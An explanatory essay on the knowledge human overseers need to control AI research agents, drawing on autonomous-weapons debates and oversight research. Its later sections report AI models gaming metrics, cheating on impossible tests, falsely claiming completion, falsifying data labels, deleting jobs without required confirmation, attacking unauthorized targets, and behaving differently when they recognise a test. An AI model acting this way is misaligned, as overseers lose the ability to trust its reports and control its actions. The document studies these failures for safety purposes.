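# What overseers of AI research agents need to know

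## Where the requirement comes from

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps, such as coding, experiments, proofs and write-ups, with little human help. An overseer is a person or team with the authority to accept, reject, redirect or stop that research. Companies that develop advanced AI now use these agents to help build their next systems, with people as overseers. A person can hold an overseer's authority without knowing when to use it. The knowledge condition is the requirement that overseers know the agent, its work and the evidence well enough for their decisions to count as control. The idea comes from an earlier debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and analysts had to say what a human operator must know before a machine's attack is under that person's control.

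Suppose an agent at an AI company proposes a change to a training recipe, the set of choices about data, rewards and numerical settings that the company uses to train a model. The agent designed the change, tested it on small models and reported that the new recipe reaches the same benchmark scores with 10% less computing power. An overseer receives the write-up, which includes two charts and a recommendation, and must approve or reject the change. She cannot understand why the change works. She also does not know how many variants the agent tried before this one, or whether anyone measured anything besides the benchmarks. She approves the change because the charts look good.

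The company will not use the recipe without her approval. But the agent did all the selecting, and she would have approved the recipe just the same if the agent had picked the best of forty noisy runs, or if the recipe damaged the model in some way that the benchmarks miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that researchers should explain such work to independent auditors, and calls approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". It adds that mistakes at this stage matter because the company may never detect a flaw once it has reached a trained model, and must retrain to remove it.

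### The information clauses

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons control. Ministers had told parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that the government needed to say what this meant, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that alone is clearly too little. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack and named three requirements. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The operator and the planners must have adequate information on the target area, why any specific object has come up as a target, the mission's objectives, and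 the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting.

The clause about why is the unusual one because it concerns how the system selects. A good map or camera can supply facts about the target area, but an operator could know the street perfectly and still not know why the system singled out one vehicle among twenty. That operator would have to examine the vehicle by some other means to tell whether the suggestion is sound.

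Article 36 did not settle how much information is adequate. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, looked at the weapons that armed forces already use. They thought some campaigners had set a standard that hardly anyone in war had ever met. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for example, had demanded in 2014 that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, but they argued that people have fired weapons without it since at least the catapult. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and sees only what sensors and computers report. They count that pilot as in control, but not a person who sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on.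 Both people act on a machine's signal, but the pilot also knows something about the missile, the possible targets and the situation, and uses it to judge whether the shot is lawful. The overseer who approved the training recipe is closer to the person with the light bulb.

From cases like these, Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about "the target, the weapon, and the context for action". The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, are good enough to make control effective. No single person needs all the information. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target relies on the lawyers, staff and commanders who chose it, though Horowitz and Scharre add that this does not justify blind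 trust. The pilot is relying on other people, each of whom is accountable for part of the decision. Their argument is hard to extend to an overseer who relies on an AI agent, because the agent cannot be held accountable for anything.

A year later, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes restated the requirement for technology in general in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. They started from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Their four elements of control are technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the potential to intervene in time; and accountability to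 a certain standard. They say the information should let the user understand the outcome sought, the technology and the process it will apply, and the context in which it will work. Transparency should let people question a system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. Moyes gave the military detail in a companion paper, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). A commander must know what kinds of object the system will treat as targets, including unintended ones, and whether its explosive has a wide or narrow blast. Many people and machines may supply this information, but at some point it must come together in an informed judgement.

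The clauses sort roughly under Horowitz and Scharre's three heads:

| | Target | Weapon | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Why the specific object came up as a target | Immediate and longer-term effects | The target area; the objectives of the mission |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Enough to judge whether striking it is lawful | How it functions, and its limitations | The circumstances of the engagement |
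| Roff and Moyes (2016) | The outcome sought, and outcomes to avoid | The technology and the process it will apply | The environment in which it will work |

The sorting is imperfect because the reason for a suggestion includes some knowledge of the weapon, and effects depend on the setting as much as on the explosive.

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that the information element adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict already obliges combatants to gather such information before an attack. That objection is serious in her own field but much weaker in AI research, where developers have little existing duty of this kind. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires developers to show that the responsible people understand their work before it may continue. Trabucco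 also makes a point that applies better to AI research. She argues that people exercise control across a weapon's whole life, from design through operational planning to engagement, so looking only at the operator in the final seconds misses most of it. An overseer who reads a finished write-up also comes in late, after someone has chosen the agent, set its task and decided what it should measure.

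### From weapons to research

Declarations about AI research can have the same gap that Article 36 found in British policy. In a 2024 consensus statement, the International Dialogues on AI Safety stated that an AI system may copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approve the step and help carry it out. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a company can comply meaningfully only if its people understand what they approve, but that still leaves open what they have to understand.

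The weapons papers suggest an answer, though this is an interpretation, since they are about the use of force, not research. Knowledge of the weapon corresponds to knowledge of the agent's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave, including in situations where nobody has tested it. The clauses about why a system suggested an object and what process it applies correspond to knowledge of methods, meaning what the agent did to reach its result and why it did that rather than something else. Knowledge of the target and its surroundings corresponds to knowledge of the state of the evidence, meaning what supports a claim, how strongly, what remains unchecked, and how far the pieces of support depend on one another. The literature on human oversight calls sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation "epistemic access".

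The overseer with the training recipe would want to know about the agent's dispositions, such as whether it tends to report only its best run. Its methods would include how many variants it tried, what size models it used, and when it decided to stop. She would also want to know whether the evidence in the two charts comes from separate experiments or from the same few runs plotted twice, and whether anyone has checked the recipe at full scale.

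The analogy is imperfect. A vehicle exists whether or not a weapon is aimed at it, but a research finding is the agent's own product, because the agent chose the experiment, ran it and reported it. Trabucco notes that operators may react differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent probability that it is not, although the two estimates are the same. When an overseer reviews a research agent's work, the agent itself has decided how to phrase the estimate. The three kinds of knowledge therefore depend on one another more than they do for a weapon, because an overseer who doubts the agent's dispositions also has reason to doubt its description of its methods.

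The weapons operator also has a fixed question to answer, which is whether the use of the weapon is lawful. An overseer has to ask whether a result is sound enough for the company's intended use, and the same result may justify running another small experiment but not retraining a flagship model.

The requirement also concerns how much a single approval covers. Article 36 insisted on control over individual attacks, and Moyes warned in 2016 that autonomy could broaden the meaning of "an attack" until a single legal judgement covered a broad operation. He added that, in settings of equal complexity, a system that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and so less under control. Research approvals can broaden in the same way. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so one contribution, such as a new training recipe, may contain hundreds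 of simultaneous agent runs. One approval can then cover much work that no person has looked at piece by piece.

### Tests in place of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues' verdict on approval without comprehension does not consider independent tests. An independent test is a check of an output whose result neither the agent nor its errors can influence. Suppose the overseer still understands nothing of the recipe, but has a separate team train one model with each recipe and score both on problems the agent has never seen. The new recipe matches the old one at lower cost. Her approval now depends on the scores and not only on the write-up, because she would have refused if the scores had dropped. If overseers can get enough good tests of this kind, they may need much less knowledge of methods, and perhaps of dispositions as well.

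An early version of this idea appears in the British doctrine that Article 36 was attacking. In a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence considered an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, without consulting a human authority. The ministry wrote that "this would be entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law and satisfied the rules of engagement. The system's demonstrated performance would then replace a person's judgement on the particular case. The ministry expected testing and certification to be extremely expensive and slow. It thought some autonomy was probably already achievable where targets are easy to distinguish and the surroundings uncluttered, but expected this to be of little help in crowded cities and coastal waters.

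Article 36 itself objected on principle. The law forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but nobody can state where harm becomes excessive. Deciding that takes a moral judgement, so there is no right answer to program into a test and compare results with.

Research contains questions of both sorts. We can measure whether a recipe saves computing power, but there is no comparably settled measure of whether it leaves the model as honest as before. An overseer who relies on a test of honesty also relies on whoever decided what the test should count. Horowitz and Scharre make testing a component of control. A pilot can meet their standard without having read the missile's guidance software, as long as the weapon has been properly tested and the pilot knows where it works and where it fails. So even for weapons, tests replace some knowledge of inner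 workings, and the dispute is over how much they can replace and for which claims.

### Research that agents already lead

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026 it said that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February, as the news site Engadget reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). "Leads" is a level on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Bodkin and colleagues quote its definition as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. They observe that this does not require understanding.

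They are right about the definition, but the 26% figure doesn't show how often supervisors approve work they don't understand. The scale records who did the work and who had authority over it, not what the supervisor knew, and a researcher who supervises Claude-led work may understand it thoroughly. The 26% is the part of Anthropic's research where approval without understanding has the most opportunity to happen.

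*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, still gives 26% for the share that Claude leads, but newer figures exist for related quantities. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people review about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and people read at most about one in a million. That review looks for misbehaviour, and there is far less public data on the share of research results that people have examined.

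There is less evidence about understanding itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company acknowledged that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. The percentage alone doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced people, who might often have chosen that option anyway. Bodkin and colleagues provide a first-hand account, though from only one researcher. They quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work.

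People still direct most of this research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal work and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that human researchers still controlled the process and attributed much of the acceleration to their use of AI as a research assistant. The newspaper reports that METR also found "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Pistillo and colleagues likewise find that senior staff still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. They now base these decisions on code and experiments that agents increasingly produce.

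## How much knowledge is enough

Nobody who approves a large piece of AI research knows everything about it, so the knowledge condition has to allow some ignorance. The amount it can allow depends on the purpose of the oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to reduce it reliably.

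### Four conditions for effective oversight

They propose four conditions. Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which she cannot do if the stop button is broken. Epistemic access is, again, sufficient knowledge of her situation. Self-control means that she can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions means that she wants to do the job properly, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

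The overseer reviewing the training recipe has causal power if the company drops the recipe when she rejects it. She lacks self-control if this is her sixtieth approval of the day and she can no longer concentrate. Her intentions do not fit the role if her bonus depends on how much computing power the recipe saves.

Epistemic access requires a sufficient understanding of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how the overseer can intervene, what each intervention would lead to, and which of those effects is best. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of her situation, as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. They don't specify how much is enough in a given context, and they defend the vagueness of "sufficient" by pointing out that contexts differ. That vagueness is reasonable in a definition, but a company needs a more specific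 standard to run an approval process.

They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. If they are right, a company cannot make an overseer responsible for a result just by asking for her signature.

The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable. People with one selectable action made better and faster decisions than the others, because the system had already removed the wrong answers. But they felt less responsible for a crash and rated their own knowledge lower. People with two selectable actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

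The participants had little experience of drones and rated themselves, so the ratings do not show that the single-option group actually knew less. Still, an overseer whose deadline leaves approval as the only practical choice is in a similar position and has little reason to study what she approves.

### Where knowledge gets lost

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until she has enough evidence to intervene. She may lack that evidence because the information is unavailable, because she doesn't detect it, or because she misinterprets it. The paper applies its framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but oversight of research can fail at the same three stages.

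Suppose the agent tried forty variants of the training recipe and kept the logs of only the best one. The most important fact about the result is that it was the best of forty, and the overseer cannot discover this by reading the write-up more carefully.

Suppose the agent kept all forty logs and linked to them in the write-up, but the overseer reads only the summary. The information is available and she fails to detect it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents over repeated interactions, warns that a user can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. The company's approval records would look the same whether the user paid close attention or not. Bodkin and colleagues quote a social media post by a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says that staff now have little choice but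 to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced, and that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier. The post describes a failure of detection, though a single post is weak evidence of how a whole company works.

At the third stage, the overseer opens the logs, notices that the benchmark scores jumped halfway through training, and takes the jump as a sign that the recipe works. A more experienced colleague would suspect that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That person can see that something has failed but can't tell what the failure means.

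Each stage needs its own remedy. A company can fix availability with rules on what agents must record, and it can improve detection with alerts and a lighter workload. Interpretation is harder to improve because it depends on the overseer's experience, clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on past judgements.

The evidence so far on whether an AI assistant can help by explaining the work is not encouraging. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) compared people reading code with and without AI assistance. They understood all four aspects of the code 50.0% of the time with assistance and 58.3% without it, and the planned analysis found no significant effect on accuracy. Their reaction times were 11.2% slower with assistance, which indicates a heavier mental workload. However, most scores were close to the maximum, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit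 on harder code.

Even an assistant that improves the overseer's comprehension may make her judgement less independent. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that two people in the same position may differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it, and that the value of a human check often depends on this. An overseer who reads an AI summary of an AI's experiment may end up adopting the agent's opinion. Sterz and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to show people the system's output only after they have made up their own minds. The overseer of the recipe could write down what she would expect to see if the recipe worked, and what would make her reject it, before she opens the write-up.

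*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating to an agent, while reviewing only aggregate patterns is too coarse to catch harm that builds up over many small steps. It recommends that overseers do more before the run, by setting rules for the agent and conditions under which it must hand a decision back, and then inspect the run afterwards and revise the rules. To write the conditions for handing back a decision, an overseer has to work out in advance which facts would change her decision.

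### Knowledge that can change a decision

Knowledge is useful to an overseer when it can change what she does. She has enough when it keeps her expected loss below a bound that the company has stated in advance. To calculate her expected loss, she multiplies the loss each kind of mistake would cause by the probability of that mistake, then adds up the results.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's results are flawed. Accepting a flawed result causes a loss of 100 units, perhaps in wasted training runs. Rejecting a sound one causes a loss of 5, because the company misses out on the improvement. Correct decisions cause no loss. An overseer who knows only this should reject everything, because her expected loss per result is then 0.90 × 5 = 4.5, compared with 0.10 × 100 = 10 if she accepts everything.

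Suppose she now inspects each result before deciding, and her inspection catches 80% of the flawed results and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. She rejects the flagged results and accepts the rest. The flawed results she misses add 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 to her expected loss per result, and the sound results she rejects add 0.90 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.45. Her expected loss falls from 4.5 to 2.45, so the inspection is worth up to 2.05 units per result.

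Then the stakes go up. The recipe is now for a flagship model, and accepting a flawed result costs 1,000.

| What the overseer does | Expected loss if accepting a flaw costs 100 | Expected loss if accepting a flaw costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 100 |
| Rejects everything | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Accepts only what passes inspection | 2.45 | 20.45 |

At the higher stakes, she should reject every result, even those that pass her inspection. If *p* is the probability that a result is flawed and *C* is the loss from accepting a flawed one, she should accept only if *pC* is less than 5(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be below 5/(*C* + 5). That limit is about 4.8% when *C* is 100 and about 0.5% when *C* is 1,000. A result that passes her inspection has a 2.4% chance of being flawed, which is low enough to accept when *C* is 100 but far too high when it is 1,000. Her knowledge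 was worth 2.05 units at the lower stakes, but it is worth nothing at the higher stakes because she rejects every result anyway.

Higher stakes call for more inspection only if the inspection is good enough to act on. With the same rate of false alarms, the overseer's inspection would have to catch about 96% of flaws before she should accept anything at the higher stakes. Inspection is also worthless at very low stakes, because if the loss from accepting a flaw is less than about 5.6, she should accept even the results it flags.

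Knowledge can be useful without being adequate. If the company sets a bound of 2 units per result, the inspection helps at the lower stakes but still leaves her above the bound. If the bound is 5, she can meet it without inspecting anything, by rejecting every result. So a company that wants its overseers to know something has to set a bound they can't meet by rejecting everything.

The overseer also needs to know how good her inspection is. In the example, its false-pass rate, the share of wrong results that it accepts, is 20%. Suppose the true rate is 50% but she still believes it is 20%, so she keeps accepting whatever passes. Her expected loss is then 5.45, which is higher than that of an overseer who knows she can't tell right results from wrong ones and rejects everything unread.

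Finally, knowledge is useful to an overseer only if she has a choice. If she must approve the recipe whatever she finds, no fact about it can lower her expected loss. This is one reason Sterz and colleagues are right to require causal power as well as epistemic access.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, though. Nobody has a long record of how often a new research agent produces flawed results, and there is no agreed way to measure the harm when a model becomes slightly less honest. Where these numbers are guesses, a company might prefer to set a minimum level of understanding that does not depend on them.

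### A fixed minimum

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding a person must retain, in a given field and role, for oversight to remain meaningful while AI does much of the work. Below it, they say, the person may still approve things but cannot govern them responsibly.

The threshold consists of three capacities. The overseer must be able to verify outputs by looking for unsupported steps and contradictions, rather than judging whether the answer sounds right. She must be able to reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure when something fails. She must also recognise when the work should not proceed, such as when evidence is missing. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another, and they want institutions to test all three from time to time without AI assistance. A software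 engineer, for example, might have to diagnose a deliberately planted bug. She would need to know what the code assumes and how it can fail, but she would not need to remember the programming language's syntax.

They give no number for the threshold and expect each field to work out its own version. Bodkin and colleagues note that nobody has yet specified how the threshold applies to frontier AI, and they try to do so with their comprehension audits.

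On the expected-loss account, the knowledge an overseer needs varies by decision, and a good test can make up for what she doesn't understand. Lin and colleagues reject this because they are concerned with what happens when the tests stop working. They argue that in normal conditions, AI assistance covers the gaps in people's understanding while that understanding decays, because people no longer practise the reasoning. When something abnormal happens, people can't recover. A more accurate AI does not remove this danger, because people who rarely see a failure get little practice in dealing with one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which oversight matters most.

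There is some evidence for this decay in knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), a study of students taking notes on lectures, the most automated tool was the easiest to use and produced the poorest comprehension. Students with an intermediate level of AI help scored highest, so the effect depends on the kind of help, not just on whether people have any. Both studies are about people learning something new, so they do not measure how fast an experienced researcher loses knowledge she already has.

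There is much less support for the claim that oversight collapses suddenly at a threshold. Lin and colleagues illustrate the claim with a curve, but the curve is not based on measurements. If the decline is gradual, a threshold can still be a sensible rule, like the pass mark in a driving test, but somebody has to choose it, and a slightly different one would work almost as well.

The claim that the capacities cannot make up for one another also looks too strong. In the high-stakes example, an overseer who knows she can't verify anything limits her loss to 4.5 per result by rejecting everything. Her awareness of her own limits protects the company, although the company also loses every sound result.

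Still, rare events can justify a minimum level of knowledge even in terms of expected loss. Suppose one result in a thousand leads to a failure that causes a loss of 10,000 units if nobody on the team can diagnose it and 2,000 if somebody can. Being able to diagnose it then reduces the expected loss by 8 units per result, about four times as much as routine inspection does. A calculation that covered only routine decisions would miss this. The two approaches therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can estimate how often such failures happen. Nobody can yet do that well for AI research agents, because companies replace them every few months, and that is a good reason to keep some minimum.

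### Reliable grounds without understanding

Behind this disagreement is an older one in philosophy, about whether a person can reasonably believe a result that she does not understand.

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people routinely accept claims without understanding the reasons for them. In his view, if a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, she has good reason to believe it too, even if she could never follow the expert's reasons. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors who depended on one another in this way. If Hardwig is right, the overseer can reasonably accept a recipe she doesn't understand, as long as she has good grounds to trust whoever does.

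That proviso is harder to meet when the expert is an AI agent. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager and a subordinate share professional training, and that the manager can ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters. They argue that an overseer can't reliably depend on either with an agent. There may also be no person in the chain who knows the reasons.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this last possibility for computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote his definition, by which a process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if she could not know them all, given her nature. Durán and Formanek take this to mean that a human being with finite time and mental capacity could not access and check every step. The forty logs are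 opaque to an overseer who has not opened them, but not essentially opaque, because she could read them. The small numerical adjustments in a training run are essentially opaque to everyone because there are too many to check.

Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. It doesn't require anyone to survey every step, a requirement that would make it unreasonable to believe the output of any large simulation. They use an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, provided the machine is still there, whereas a good espresso from a bad machine is just luck.

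They list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the real world
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that hold across models with different structures, such as two simulations of an epidemic built in different ways
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
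- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic

An overseer could look for the same grounds in a research agent's work without having to follow its reasoning. Proof assistants, which check every step of a formally written proof, provide an especially strong version of the first ground.

Julian Newman, one of several critics of this view, thinks its supporters accept opacity too readily. He sees opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering and thinks people can understand and correct a program with a good modular structure. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one layer from people who work on another. Their reply is sound, but Newman's point still matters in practice for research agents. Much of what an overseer cannot see, such as the number of discarded runs, is hidden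 only because nobody asked the agent to record it.

Another objection is that the reliability of a process depends on how one describes it. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) raises this against reliabilism in general. An agent may be right 95% of the time on training recipes, 70% of the time on recipes that change the reward, and have no record on recipes of this size. The overseer needs some understanding of the work to decide which of these applies to her case. Goldman's proviso is also a problem, because when a company replaces its agent with a new model, the old track record describes a process that is no longer in use.

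Another question is why anyone should trust the check. Traditional reliabilism does not require a person to show that her method is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek think this fails to describe what scientists do, so they also require a researcher who relies on a verification procedure to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons rest on further methods, which need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot tell where the chain ends.

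For an overseer, their added requirement matters more than the unfinished chain. In the inspection with the misjudged false-pass rate, she relied on a method without good reasons to think it reliable, and ended up worse off than if she had not inspected at all. In practice, she can stop the chain when another check would no longer change her decision. Reliable grounds can therefore be enough for accepting a result she doesn't understand, as long as she understands the grounds.

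### Knowing that and knowing why

For some decisions, an overseer needs to know more than that the recipe works. She may know that it saves 10% of computing power without knowing why. That is enough if the company plans to use it on models of the size the agent tested, and for the same tasks. Rejecting the recipe requires even less knowledge, because she only has to know that the evidence falls short.

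The overseer needs more evidence to approve using the recipe beyond the tested conditions. If the recipe works because it removes duplicate documents from the training data, it will probably also work for a larger model trained on the same data. If it works because small models happen to tolerate a faster learning rate, the gain may vanish at full scale or the training run may fail. Both explanations fit the same charts, so the overseer needs either to know which one is true or to pay for a test at the larger scale. If that test would cost as much as the training run itself, the only way to save money is to know why the recipe works.

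To redirect the agent, an overseer also needs some idea of why an experiment failed. If she knows only that it failed, she can tell the agent to try again but not what to try. Lin and colleagues expect an overseer to answer questions of this sort in an emergency, such as which assumption failed and what evidence contradicts the recommendation. The expected-loss example doesn't show the value of such knowledge because it gives the overseer only two actions. If she can also repair a flawed result, knowing why it is flawed is useful in the strict sense, since it can change what she does.

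Often nobody in the field knows why a trained model behaves as it does, so there are limits to how much understanding anyone can demand. Even Bodkin and colleagues would not expect researchers to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. In those cases the company has to proceed by testing, in steps small enough that it can tolerate a failure at any of them.

An overseer needs to know less to stop an agent than to restart it. A reasonable suspicion that something is wrong is enough reason to stop it, and waiting for an explanation could be dangerous. Before she lets it start again, she needs to know what went wrong, because otherwise she can't tell whether the fix removed the cause or only the symptom she noticed.

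## Knowing the agent's dispositions

An overseer who has stopped an agent can judge a proposed fix only if she knows whether the fault was an accident or a habit. Suppose the agent that designed the training recipe let benchmark questions leak into the training data. Removing the questions solves the problem if the leak was an accident. But if the agent tends to raise scores by whatever means it finds, it will probably do something similar on its next task, where she may not notice. She needs to know about such dispositions because she can't test the agent in every situation where she will use it.

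### Five dispositions

| Disposition | What the agent might do with the training recipe | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric | Raise the benchmark score without improving the model | Whether to accept the score as evidence |
| Overstating unfinished work | Claim a check for leaked questions that it never ran | Whether to build on the result or send it back |
| Reporting selectively | Show only the best of forty runs | Whether to ask for more runs before approving |
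| Exceeding the authorised scope | Change a setting that other teams rely on | What access to grant, and whether to let the agent run unattended |
| Withholding effort | Miss a flaw that it could have found | Whether to believe a report that nothing is wrong, or to drop a line of research that seems to have failed |

An agent can have any of these dispositions without wanting to harm the company. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that even agents that don't sabotage research on purpose could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a model is safe. One of their reasons is that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people don't notice.

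Developers have published examples of several of these dispositions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a training task in which the model had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. It repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its private reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explaining the change. In an audit session, the model deleted 120 jobs despite a reminder to get fresh confirmation from the user before any deletion. It had decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough. There is much less evidence that agents withhold effort of their own accord. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no case of it, and OpenAI's clearest evidence comes from tests in which it told a model to underperform.

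### Published cheating rates

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from the developers' documents. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. An agent can't pass an impossible task honestly, so an overseer shouldn't expect these rates in routine coding. But nobody knows in advance whether a research problem has a solution, so a research agent will sometimes get a task that it can't complete.

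Telling the agent not to cheat helps only partly. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, and 20% when it was told not to cheat. For Claude Opus 4.6, the instruction reduced the rate from 45% to 37.5%.

Some newer models cheat far less, but the figures depend heavily on the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives cheating rates from a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan: 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5's rate is 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Its rate is about 30% on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational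 Awareness*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026).

The ranking of agents varies less from test to test than their cheating rates do. Claude does far better than Grok and Gemini on both Gray Swan's tracker and CheatBench, so an overseer can use such results to choose an agent, but she can't treat 4.1%, 11% or 30% as the probability that Opus 5.5 will cheat on her task.

### What a behavioural test assumes

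A behavioural test puts the agent in a constructed situation and records what it does. It can show that an agent sometimes misbehaves in that situation, and which of two models does so more often. To apply the result to her own work, the overseer has to assume that her situation resembles the test in the ways that affect the agent's behaviour.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, show how much depends on this assumption. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI chose the hardest exercises and placed a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent was not authorized to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and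 it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

UK AISI gave Astra other difficult security exercises, in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. UK AISI's results suggest that overseers should state the limits of a task explicitly. An overseer who had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that Astra respects those limits.

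Rare behaviour is hard to find. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a 100-run test would miss the behaviour 84% of the time. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

### When the agent recognises a test

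Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use, because the model may act differently when it thinks the situation is real.

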